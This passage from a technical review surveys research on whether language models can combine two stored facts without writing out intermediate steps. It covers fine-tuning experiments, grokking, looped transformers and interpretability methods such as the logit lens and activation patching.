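That 20 per cent should be compared with a baseline, because some of the answers are easy to guess. When Shi reran the benchmark, Llama 3 8B answered 8 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly before learning any of the invented facts and 17 per cent afterwards. Qwen2.5 7B went from 9 to 11 per cent. The effect is clear for Llama and barely visible for Qwen. Llama's loss was also well below its loss on shuffled answers. Guessing common answers can't explain that gap, because shuffling keeps them just as common. Since the links between people and entities were invented, Llama must have combined the new fact with the old one.

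### An output that is not an input

Balesni and colleagues suspect that training never connects the bridge's two roles, as the answer to the first lookup and the starting point of the second. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training rewards an internal state that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it starts from the state produced by reading "Hay". Nothing requires these two states to be similar, so the first lookup may produce a state that the second can't use. Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model then reads the name it has just produced.

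This explanation doesn't fit the mixed case well. The model learns "Scala" as an output there too, so it should also fail to look up Scala's creator. Balesni and colleagues call its success surprising and don't explain it.

One way to reconcile the two is to treat the mismatch as a matter of degree, since even the mixed case mostly fails. Llama answered 67 per cent of Shi's questions when they named the real entity. Combining the facts perfectly would have raised its score from the baseline of 8 per cent to that level, a gain of 59 points, but plain fine-tuning raised it by 9.

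Shi then tried to remove the mismatch. He added a training term that compares two hidden states in the same layer. One, h(d), comes from a description of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person. The other, e(o), comes from the original model reading the entity's name in the sentence "This is about" followed by the name. The term is

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²,

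which is zero when the two states are identical. With this term, and another that keeps other people's facts unchanged, Llama's score on the mixed questions rose from 17 to 49 per cent. Unlike Balesni and colleagues' extra term, it required no two-hop questions in training.

On a related benchmark of edited facts about real people and things, Shi compared different targets for h(d), with everything else the same. Using the state of a model that has read the entity's name gave 62 to 71 per cent, depending on the model. Using the output vector for the name gave 22 to 23 per cent, and using its input embedding gave 25 to 27. These last two are close to the targets that Balesni and colleagues used in their failed repair. A usable bridge apparently has to resemble the model's state after it has read the entity's name, several layers after the input.

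The wrong answers also support the mismatch hypothesis. Models with ordinary fine-tuning gave the bridge as their answer in 25 to 56 per cent of their errors on this benchmark. For example, a model that had learned that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia completed a sentence about the official language of her country with "Latvia".

None of this explains why wholly invented chains do so much worse than mixed ones. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, suggest that pretraining connects an entity's two roles when a model copies or restates text. Small networks they trained from scratch began to combine facts once the data included examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself. But Balesni and colleagues used ordinary words such as "Hay" and "Showing" as names, because each is a single token, and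 Llama must have copied these words many times, so copying alone is not enough. Llama probably lacked a representation of Hay as a person with a birthplace.

### What pretraining contributes

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested new facts as either the first or the second step of a two-step chain. In one dataset, a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and must say what language people speak in his city. In the other, it learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and must name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They ranked all the answers in the dataset by the probability that OLMo 7B gave them and recorded the rank of the correct one, where 0 is best. They also repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen.

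| Layers kept fixed during fine-tuning | Average rank, new fact first | Average rank, new fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 of 32 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 of 32 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly. Fine-tuning can evidently store a fact in both early layers, where it serves as a first hop, and late layers, where it serves as a second. Ordinary fine-tuning may already put copies in both places, which may be why forcing facts into the right order helped so little in Balesni and colleagues' experiments.

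Feng and colleagues use the term "extractive structures" for the parts of a network that find a newly stored fact and turn it into an answer. They argue that these form in pretraining when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already stored, because it can then learn to derive the implication from that fact. If the implication comes before the fact, the model can only memorise the implication.

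To test this, the researchers assigned each city an animal and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They first trained models on both the "dax" facts and the "wug" implications for some people, then on only the "dax" facts for others. The models could infer the second group's animals if the first stage had presented the facts before the implications or mixed the two, but did much worse if all the implications had come first.

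The researchers also took the weight change from learning the implications and added it to a copy of the model that had learned a reshuffled set of facts. The average rank of the animals that followed from the reshuffled facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, they added the weight change from learning the implications without the facts, and the average rank was 8.38. The model had therefore learned a way of using facts as well as particular answers.

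In the animal experiment, the model learned both the person's city and the city's animal in fine-tuning, so a chain can work without a fact from pretraining. But the training had already used each city's animal in implications about other people. None of Balesni and colleagues' solved chains used Hay's birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit in networks trained from scratch, where a fact worked as a second hop only if training had already used it as one.

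The new mayors are an exception, since no training question had used them as a second hop. However, their cities were real, and OLMo's training data had probably mentioned Tokyo thousands of times under various descriptions. An experiment could join two new facts through a real entity, for example by teaching a model that Russ works in Tokyo and that Hay is Tokyo's mayor. If the model could then name the mayor of the city where Russ works, Balesni and colleagues' chains would have failed because the bridge was unfamiliar, not because both facts were new.

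Shi's benchmark includes cases with two new facts about real entities, and models trained with his extra term answered 85 to 89 per cent of them correctly. But each case had its own LoRA, trained to produce that case's new answers, so a model could succeed by naming the object it had just learned, without combining the two facts.

Facts from pretraining also differ in how useful they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. Facts that a simple linear method could read from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning were more likely to be active. Whether a fact could be read this way predicted new inferences better than the model's ability to recall it did. The distinction may help explain why scores in the mixed case varied so much between kinds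 of entity.

### Valid inferences and false ones

A model that draws a correct conclusion from a new fact may be following an association without understanding why the two belong together. In *Generalization or Hallucination*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters where fictional people live. For a fifth of these people, the training data also stated what language they speak, and the models had to infer it for the rest. Other versions paired cities with the wrong languages or used unrelated properties, such as a person's country and the programming language they use.

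With the real languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13 among ten candidates, where 0 is the top rank. The invented pairings gave worse ranks, but the models often learned these too, from only four examples of each pairing. A model that knew only which five candidates were of the right type would average 2, and in half of the 20 combinations of model and invented pairing, the average was below 1.

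Huang and colleagues conclude that the same process produces both valid inferences and hallucinations. "Hallucination" is a little harsh, since the invented rule held without exception in the training data and a person might have drawn the same conclusion. But the result does show that a model that infers "speaks French" from "lives in Paris" may not be distinguishing a real connection from a coincidence.

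One explanation of the process comes from a one-layer transformer, in which part of the computation multiplies by two matrices in turn, W_O W_Vᵀ. When training adjusts the two matrices separately, it tends towards solutions in which their product has a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Such a matrix relies on a few shared patterns. If several people who live in Paris speak French, one pattern can cover them all and also apply to a new Parisian. When the two matrices were merged into one, the network learned the training data but did not make this inference.

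This account also predicts the failure on invented chains. Every city in Huang and colleagues' data had many residents, but Hay has only one spouse. A model therefore can't learn from other people that being married to Hay is associated with Showing, and then apply that to Russ.

### Facts the model has but cannot reach

The single-hop scores in these experiments may overstate what the models learned. Balesni and colleagues tested recall with the same questions they had used in training, and Jang and colleagues showed that a model can recall facts perfectly when asked in one form and not at all when asked in another. Training four times as long did not help. Retrieval depended heavily on the last few words before the answer. Across 16 forms of request, average accuracy was 2 per cent when only the last word matched the training sentence and 97 per cent when the last four did.

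Jang and colleagues traced the problem to the hidden state just before the answer. When they replaced this state in failing requests with the state from successful ones, accuracy rose from 0 to 96 per cent. States from requests about a different fact worked almost as well. Shifting the state while the model learned the facts, without changing the training sentences, also raised accuracy on one form of request from 2 to 94 per cent.

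The two-hop failure seems to involve more than an unfamiliar form of request for Hay's birthplace. Jang and colleagues could teach a new form using other facts, even facts about currencies when the test was about capitals. But Balesni and colleagues gave their models the two-hop form for 450 other chains, in 30 wordings each, and it didn't help. Jang and colleagues' models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and may have been more sensitive to wording than Llama 3 8B.

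Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, suggest that the network stores the new fact but the fact doesn't reach the layers that could use it. Copying hidden states from one layer to another often repaired a failed inference, so they proposed training a model's middle layers to resemble its late ones. In Shi's comparison, this method scored 11 to 25 per cent on questions that required a new bridge, while plain fine-tuning scored 30 per cent. The diagnosis may still be right, because the late layers could hold the fact in a form suited to producing a word, the form Shi found unusable.

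According to *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a model may retrieve a fact learned in fine-tuning while it processes the entity's name, or only at the last token before the answer. If it retrieves the first fact in a chain only at the last token, it is probably too late to use that fact to look up the second.

### Spurious success and spurious failure

Based on their results, Balesni and colleagues warn against two opposite errors. In a spurious success, a model gives right answers from memory or through a shortcut, and researchers credit it with reasoning. In a spurious failure, an artificial experiment hides an ability that the model has in ordinary conditions. They overgeneralised from a failure themselves in the first version of their paper, "The Two-Hop Curse" (2024), where they said that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. In the revised version, they say that language models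 are undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning.

The choice of measurement can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate how well a model combines facts. With ten other couples in each document, accuracy suggested that Llama had learned nothing about the combined facts, but the loss showed that it had learned a little. In the mixed case, accuracy of about 20 per cent looks more impressive if one assumes that guessing would score zero.

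The training procedure can also make test results misleading. On Shi's benchmark, plain fine-tuning scored 81 to 89 per cent on two-hop questions whose answer was the newly taught object, but only about 30 per cent when the new object was the bridge. The higher scores may overstate the ability to combine facts, because a model trained for 40 rounds to output one name may output it whatever the question. Training can also hide that ability. Feng and colleagues often found that their models drew inferences only at certain learning rates, so an experimenter who tried a single unsuitable rate would have reported a failure. Balesni and colleagues tested learning rate, number of training rounds and paraphrasing, and found that none of them explained the gap between their invented and mixed chains.

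Artificial features of the invented chains may have contributed to the failure. Each bridge occurred in exactly two facts and at most one two-hop question, whereas a real person or city occurs in many of both, which favours learning a general procedure over memorising answers. The experiment is strong evidence that the four models could not combine facts about people who appeared only in separate facts during fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining, which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra have since chained over two or more hops.

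## Training a model to chain facts

Balesni and colleagues trained their models on 450 solved chains, and the models still couldn't chain new facts without writing out the steps. Other researchers have used far more examples, often with small networks trained from scratch so that pretraining can't affect the result. These networks can learn to chain facts, but often only facts that already appeared in a chain during training.

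### Random walks

Misra, dos Santos and Shakeri (2023), in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, taught models facts first and then how to chain them. They fine-tuned two versions of Google's T5, with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, on roughly 95,000 Wikidata facts until the models could complete about 96 per cent of them. They then froze the weights and trained a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors placed before the input and adjusted in training much as weights are. The vectors need not correspond to any words.

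The training examples were random walks, paths that follow randomly chosen links through the knowledge graph. The model received the first entity and two relations and had to write out the whole path, including the bridge entity. Before answering a question in ordinary language, the model used a second soft prompt to turn "Where was David Beckham's daughter born?" into "David Beckham; daughter; place of birth".

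The larger model answered 29.4 per cent of new two-hop questions this way, compared with 13.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. The smaller model did better with ordinary fine-tuning (11.2 per cent against 8.6).

The random walks may not account for all of the larger model's gain. The model trained on them wrote down the bridge entity before the answer, while the fine-tuned model had to answer immediately. Rewriting the question also put it into the form in which the model had learned its facts, which may matter a great deal. When Misra and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on one-hop questions in ordinary English, it answered only 44 per cent of new ones correctly. A better control would have been a model fine-tuned to write out the path for each training question, without training on random walks.

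### Grokking

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied latent reasoning in a network with no pretraining. Their artificial graph had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 facts about each entity, or 40,000 facts in total. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. The model had to answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps.

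After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99 per cent of its training examples but answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call it grokking when a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much two solutions must store. A network that memorises must store the 40,000 facts and all 273,600 answers, while one that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network learns to memorise first, but weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, which favours the solution that stores less.

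As this explanation predicts, grokking came sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact, since the network then had more to memorise. With 18 questions per fact, the network answered 96.7 per cent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the graph without changing this ratio made no difference, but stronger weight decay sped grokking up.

### A familiar bridge and a new one

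The network succeeded on only some new questions. To illustrate the difference, suppose a network learns these six facts from a graph of six people and practises two chained questions, "Who is the boss of Ann's friend?" (Dan) and "Who is the doctor of Cleo's friend?" (Eve).

| Fact | Practice question that uses it |
|---|---|
| Ann's friend is Bob | Boss of Ann's friend |
| Bob's boss is Dan | Boss of Ann's friend |
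| Cleo's friend is Bob | Doctor of Cleo's friend |
| Bob's doctor is Eve | Doctor of Cleo's friend |
| Dan's friend is Eve | None |
| Eve's boss is Fay | None |

One test question is "Who is the boss of Cleo's friend?" The question is new, but the practice questions used both of the facts it needs, and Cleo's friend, Bob, has already been a bridge. Another is "Who is the boss of Dan's friend?" The network has learned that Dan's friend is Eve and that Eve's boss is Fay, but no practice question used Eve as the bridge.

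Wang and colleagues' network learned to answer questions like the one about Cleo. It never learned to answer questions made up entirely of isolated facts, which training had presented only on their own. The researchers continued training for two million steps and saw no improvement.

In the six-person graph, Eve is unfamiliar as a bridge because the only fact that leads on from her is isolated. In Wang and colleagues' graph, each entity had 20 such facts, and the researchers isolated 5 per cent of the facts at random, or about one per entity. Nearly every bridge in the test had therefore already served as a bridge in training, through its other facts, but the network still failed. Practice using one fact about Bob apparently doesn't prepare a network to use another.

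Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, traced the problem to the second hop. They trained a network on questions that used certain facts as the first hop but never as the second. The network failed test questions that needed those facts as the second hop, although its performance on other questions did not change. A network trained only on two-hop questions, without any single facts, also learned to answer new ones, and adding the single facts only sped up its learning.

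In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025), networks answering without written steps failed whenever training had systematically left out a component of either hop. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, isolated facts did begin to work as first hops, but only late in training, so the length of training might explain why the two studies disagree about the first hop.

A task that needs two facts but no bridge doesn't have this limit. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age, and the networks succeeded even with facts that had never been used in a comparison during training. The network could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of any fact in its upper layers.

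### The cost of longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on paths of two to four hops. For three and four hops, they increased the number of training questions until the network answered at least 80 per cent of new questions correctly.

| Graph | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
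| 250 entities, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 entities, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The increase is steep, but three path lengths and a few widely spaced training sizes aren't enough to establish the exact shape of the curve. The number of possible questions grows even faster. In the larger graph, a path can start from any of 100 people and each hop can use any of 20 relations, so there are 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions of k hops. The training questions made up half of these at two hops, a quarter at three and an eighth at four.

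The model needs so many training questions mostly because there are so many combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation for the first hop and one for the second, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Training order also matters. A network trained first on two-hop questions, with three-hop and then four-hop questions added later, needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

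Inside the network, the researchers found that lower layers handle the early hops and higher layers the later ones. They also prove that, in the worst case, a transformer whose attention doesn't depend on the entity in the question needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. The bound is very weak in practice. For a network as small as theirs (d = 768, H = 12) with 16-bit values, it calls for a second layer only when a chain is longer than about 1.2 million hops. The case for needing more layers at three or four hops therefore rests on the experiments.

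### Nine ways to write the training text

The networks above trained on artificial questions. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tested whether different kinds of pretraining text could help a network chain facts about new people. The network was GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with one friend and one enemy.

For half of the people, the pretraining text contained extra material, which in most versions combined two facts. An implicit sentence said that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, while an explicit one also named the friend, Delia Crane. Other versions gave the same information as triples. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of these people. They tested it on the remaining quarter (the "exposed" column) and on the other half of the people, whose facts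 the text had never combined.

| Extra pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed | Two-hop accuracy, never exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Implicit sentences | 54% | 1% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% | 2% |
| Implicit triples | 71% | 1% |
| Explicit triples | 2% | 2% |
| Implicit and explicit triples | 69% | 1% |
| Implicit and explicit sentences | 68% | 1% |
| Implicit and explicit, sentences and triples | 76% | 1% |
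| All of the above | 71% | 1% |

Training on explicit text alone did not help, probably because the network can then predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane", which takes only one hop. No format helped with the people in the last column, although the network that scored 76 per cent answered 82 per cent of single-hop questions about them correctly.

The network may have reached 76 per cent more through memory than through composition. An implicit sentence about Marcus Halloway can state the answer to a later test question, so the network may only have to recall it. On questions where it got both single hops right, the network scored 60 per cent. If the two figures cover the same questions, it did better when it got at least one single hop wrong, whereas one would expect a network that composed facts to do worse.

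### What the upper layers never practise

Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on a graph like Wang and colleagues' and sorted the test questions into Ye and colleagues' four types. To show all four types in the six-person graph, we need a seventh fact, that Fay's friend is Bob, which is also isolated. In the labels below, "in" means that at least one training question chained the fact, and "out" means that the fact was isolated.

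| Type (first fact, second fact) | Example | Path | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In, in | Boss of Cleo's friend | Cleo → Bob → Dan | Close to 100% |
| Out, in | Boss of Fay's friend | Fay → Bob → Dan | Over 80%, later in training |
| In, out | Boss of Bob's doctor | Bob → Eve → Fay | Near zero |
| Out, out | Boss of Dan's friend | Dan → Eve → Fay | Near zero |

The outcome depends on the second fact. On all four types of question, the lower layers formed a representation of the bridge by about layer 5. To find out whether this representation depended on how the network had reached the bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one taken from a different fact. In our example, they would replace the layer-5 state for "Ann's friend" with the state for "Cleo's friend", who is also Bob. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, so the network represented Bob differently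 in different contexts. Later the answer usually stayed correct. Replacements from chained facts began to work as accuracy rose on in–in questions, and replacements from isolated facts began to work as it rose on out–in questions.

The network has trouble with two-hop questions because its upper layers haven't been trained to look up the second fact. When it learns that Eve's boss is Fay, its lower layers do the lookup, and the upper layers only have to turn the resulting representation of Fay into an output. In a two-hop question that goes through Eve, the representation of Eve appears only around layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up her boss.

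Two tests support this account. In the first, a linear transformation of the network's state at layer 5 predicted its final state almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to do a lookup. The second test blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 so that the last token could no longer receive information from the relevant earlier position. Accuracy barely fell on single facts but dropped almost to zero on two-hop questions. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect.

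Zhang and colleagues also repaired much of the failure by training the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as hidden states. Accuracy on in–out and out–out questions rose substantially, even though this training included no new two-hop questions.

Pretrained models may not have the same limit. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 7B could use a newly learned fact about who a city's mayor is as the second hop, presumably because its later layers had learned to use similar facts during pretraining.

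### Using the same layers twice

Because a looped transformer reuses its layers, it doesn't need a second copy of each fact. If f stands for one pass through the layers, the network computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾),

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the embedded question and h⁽ʳ⁾ is the internal state after r passes. If the first pass finds Eve, the second can look up her boss with the same weights that learned "Eve's boss is Fay".

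Wang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of a network made isolated facts usable, though only slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, sharing weights the same way raised accuracy to 97 per cent on in–out questions and 84 per cent on out–out questions. Results varied with the network's size and set-up, and an appendix gives an accuracy of about 60 per cent on out–out questions.

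In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passes a network made through the same four-layer block. With one pass, the network never learned to chain isolated facts. With two passes it learned in about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four passes in about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network with the same amount of computation as two passes failed, so the improvement came from repeating the weights rather than from the extra depth.

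In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test using two graphs with the same 50 relations but different entities, 500 in each. They trained a plain looped network on the single facts of both graphs but on two-hop questions about only the first, so no entity in the second graph had served as a bridge during training. The network correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new two-hop questions about the first graph and 8.3 per cent about the second.

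In both graphs, the network's state after the first pass gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1, so the first pass was not at fault. But that state barely resembled the bridge's input embedding, so the second pass started from an unfamiliar kind of input. Without training the network further, Fu and colleagues mixed the predicted bridge's embedding into the state between the two passes. Accuracy on the second graph rose to 25.9 per cent when the embedding made up 10 per cent of the mixture, and approached 100 per cent when it made up about half.

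Balesni and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch in ordinary models, but embeddings worked poorly as a fix in Shi's experiments. The difference probably arises because an ordinary model must use the bridge partway through its layers, while a looped network starts again at the first layer, which normally takes embeddings as input.

### Training on every token

Most of these controlled experiments trained networks to predict only the answer, but language models learn to predict every token, which can interfere with chaining. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied this difference with two separate graphs like those of Fu and colleagues, written as short sentences such as "Ann's friend's boss is Dan".

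Baton is a family of looped networks that make two passes. Between the passes, the network converts an internal prediction into an embedding and stores it in an extra slot, from which the second pass can read the bridge. The position that gives the answer can read the slots of earlier positions but not its own. Otherwise, the network could copy a memorised answer from the first pass and would never learn to use the bridge.

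The table shows the average accuracy on two-hop questions about the second graph, where no entity had served as a bridge in training. The peak is the highest accuracy during training, and the final level covers the last 500 of 3,000 rounds.

| Design | Answer only, peak | Answer only, final | Every token, peak | Every token, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 96% or more | 0% | 0% |
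| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |

Baton-H failed with every-token training because the network had to do two conflicting things at one position. After "Ann's friend's", it has to identify the friend as Bob, but it is also trained to predict the next word, "boss". When Zhang and Chen removed that training target, accuracy rose to a peak of 93 per cent and then fell to 6 per cent. Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by computing the bridge (here, Bob) in a separate stream that has no next word to predict. Its accuracy still fell after the peak, ending between 14 and 86 per cent across six runs.

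During Baton-Q₀'s decline, the network still recalled each individual fact about the second graph and usually found the right bridge. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss occurred in the second hop. One possible cause was chance in the training set, which contains only some of the possible sentences about each person. To correct for this, the researchers replaced the observed next words with probabilities that treated all entities alike, but accuracy still declined. They kept this correction and removed every target except the answer from the two-hop sentences, and accuracy then stayed at 99 to 100 per cent. Predicting the other words in those sentences evidently causes the decline, but nobody yet knows how.

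Fu and colleagues built a design called DiscoLoop on their embedding result and reported nearly perfect results on both graphs. Zhang and Chen could not reproduce this success either. In 32 runs, DiscoLoop answered almost no questions about the second graph, because its second pass copied the answer from the first pass. When they prevented this copying, two runs reached 97 and 100 per cent. The original paper doesn't specify some training settings, and one of them may explain the difference.

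These were tiny networks trained on a single sentence pattern, with only two two-hop sentences for each fact in the first graph. Plain looped networks failed completely in this setup but succeeded in Kohli and colleagues' experiments, which had about seven two-hop sentences per fact and isolated facts instead of whole entities. The results are a reason to check whether large looped models such as GPT-6 Astra get worse at chaining facts about unfamiliar entities as training continues, but they don't show that this happens.

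### Kinds of generalisation

A test question can be new in several ways, and success with one kind says little about the others.

| What is new in the test | Ordinary networks trained from scratch | Looped networks |
|---|---|---|
| The question, from facts that training had chained separately | Learned, often after long training | Learned, but less reliably with few practice questions |
| The use of a fact as a second hop | Failed | Learned in most set-ups |
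| The entities, which training never used in a chain | Failed | 8% for a plain loop, nearly 100% for two Baton designs trained only on answers |
| The combination of relations | Learned in one four-hop experiment | Hardly tested |
| The length of the path | Failed at three hops after practice on two | Learned up to a limit, with extra passes |

Most of these experiments provide very little evidence about new relation pairs. Wang and colleagues' 200 relations form 40,000 ordered pairs, and each pair occurred about seven times on average in the 273,600 training questions, so almost every test question used a familiar pair. Yao and colleagues' gradual training provides better evidence, although they did not design it to test this. Their 20 relations form 160,000 sequences of four, so 100,000 random four-hop questions would leave about half of the sequences unseen. The network still answered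 the test questions perfectly, so it must have handled many new sequences. However, it had already practised the shorter combinations within them.

Unlike the network that failed with new entities, Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's tuned Llama models improved on questions whose bridge entities never occurred in fine-tuning. Those entities were real, and pretraining had probably already combined facts about many of them, so fine-tuning could teach a model when to use connections it had stored earlier. A network trained from scratch on isolated facts has no such connections, so its failure doesn't show that fine-tuning can't help a pretrained model with people covered well in its pretraining data.

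For longer paths, the number of passes matters as well as the training data. The GPT-2 networks trained on combined biographies still answered only about 1 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, even when they did well on two-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues found that looped networks could follow chains longer than any they had trained on if they made more passes at test time. Varying the number of passes during training helped most. But too many passes turned correct answers into wrong ones. This problem, known as overthinking, kept the networks from following very long chains.

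## What happens inside the network

Researchers could trace the failures of small networks because they had chosen everything those networks were trained on. Pretrained models are much larger, and their training data is mostly unknown. Researchers can still look inside these models to check whether they represent the bridge entity and whether the answer depends on it. The same methods can test whether a model handles facts in its prompt differently from stored facts, and whether a demonstration affects its internal states the same way fine-tuning does.

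### Three tools

The logit lens reads a hidden state as a word. It takes the step that normally turns the final state into token probabilities and applies it to a state x from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(x)),

where norm rescales the state and the matrix W_U turns it into a score for each token. Suppose a model processes the phrase "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". A high probability for "Stevie" in a middle layer would mean that the state contains information about Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names.

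Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the network into another. A researcher might run the "Superstition" question but replace the state at the end of the song's title with one from a question about the singer of "Thriller". If the model then names Michael Jackson's mother, the later layers must have used the new state. However, that state may encode the song as well as the singer, so this test alone doesn't show which of the two the later layers used.

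A circuit is a set of parts of the network that together perform a task. Circuit tracing maps how parts of the network affect one another between the prompt and the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map might show a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, a direct path from Dallas to Austin, or both.

Decoding a bridge entity shows only that it is present. To show that the model uses the bridge, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

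### The bridge in questions about stored facts

In early 2024, before they built SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 models 45,595 two-hop prompts. They used the logit lens to measure the probability of the bridge entity's first token at the end of its description. In one prompt, the description was "the singer of 'Superstition'" and the bridge entity was Stevie Wonder. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation is the stricter test because the song's title stays in the prompt, so an association between the song and Stevie Wonder would affect both versions.

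To test the second hop, they shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increased the bridge's probability, then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
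| First hop: bridge more probable than with another song or other entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop: bridge more probable than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop: nudge brings the prediction closer to the one-hop prediction | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is substantial and grows with model size, while the evidence for the second is weaker and doesn't grow. The second-hop test also counts even a small movement in the right direction as a success.

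In the 7B model, 46 per cent of prompts passed both the second-hop test and the first-hop test with another entity. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but close to the roughly 45 per cent (0.71 × 0.64) expected if the two results were unrelated. A model that composed its answers to some prompts and took shortcuts on others should have passed both tests more often. However, results varied widely between combinations of relations, and the evidence for both hops was strong for some, such as the anthem of the country led by a given president.

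Biran and colleagues studied where in the network each hop happens. They used Patchscopes, a form of patching that inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt to make the model describe that state. They looked for the bridge at the end of the phrase in the original prompt that describes it, and for the answer at the end of that whole prompt. In every case that the model got wrong, it could answer each hop correctly on its own.

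| Model and result | Bridge found | Average layer | Answer found | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, right | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, right | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

In Llama 3 8B, the bridge was present as often when the model failed as when it succeeded, so finding it is little help in predicting whether the model will answer correctly. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge often appears too late for the second lookup, as in the "Imagine" example. In four of their six models, the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

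They tested this explanation by back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier layer in a run on the same prompt, and lets the network continue from there. This gives the model a partial second pass, somewhat like a looped transformer's. Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token they patched.

These figures are upper limits, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. With so many attempts, some could produce a common answer by chance. Counting how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer of the same type would show how much this matters. The result still fits the layer mismatch that Zhang and colleagues found in networks trained from scratch.

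Newer tools also find bridges that the model never names. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains a small adapter that lets a model describe its own hidden states in words. When Llama 3.1 8B correctly completed a sentence about the birthplace of the author of *The Republic* with "Athens", the adapter detected Plato, the bridge, but only after the model had processed the word "Republic". Again, detecting the bridge doesn't show that the model uses it.

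### Moving the bridge to the answer

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that carry the bridge to the end of the prompt. An attention step has many parallel units called heads, and each can move different information. Kim and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B for heads that mattered when the model had to find the bridge itself but not when the prompt named it. They used the same questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

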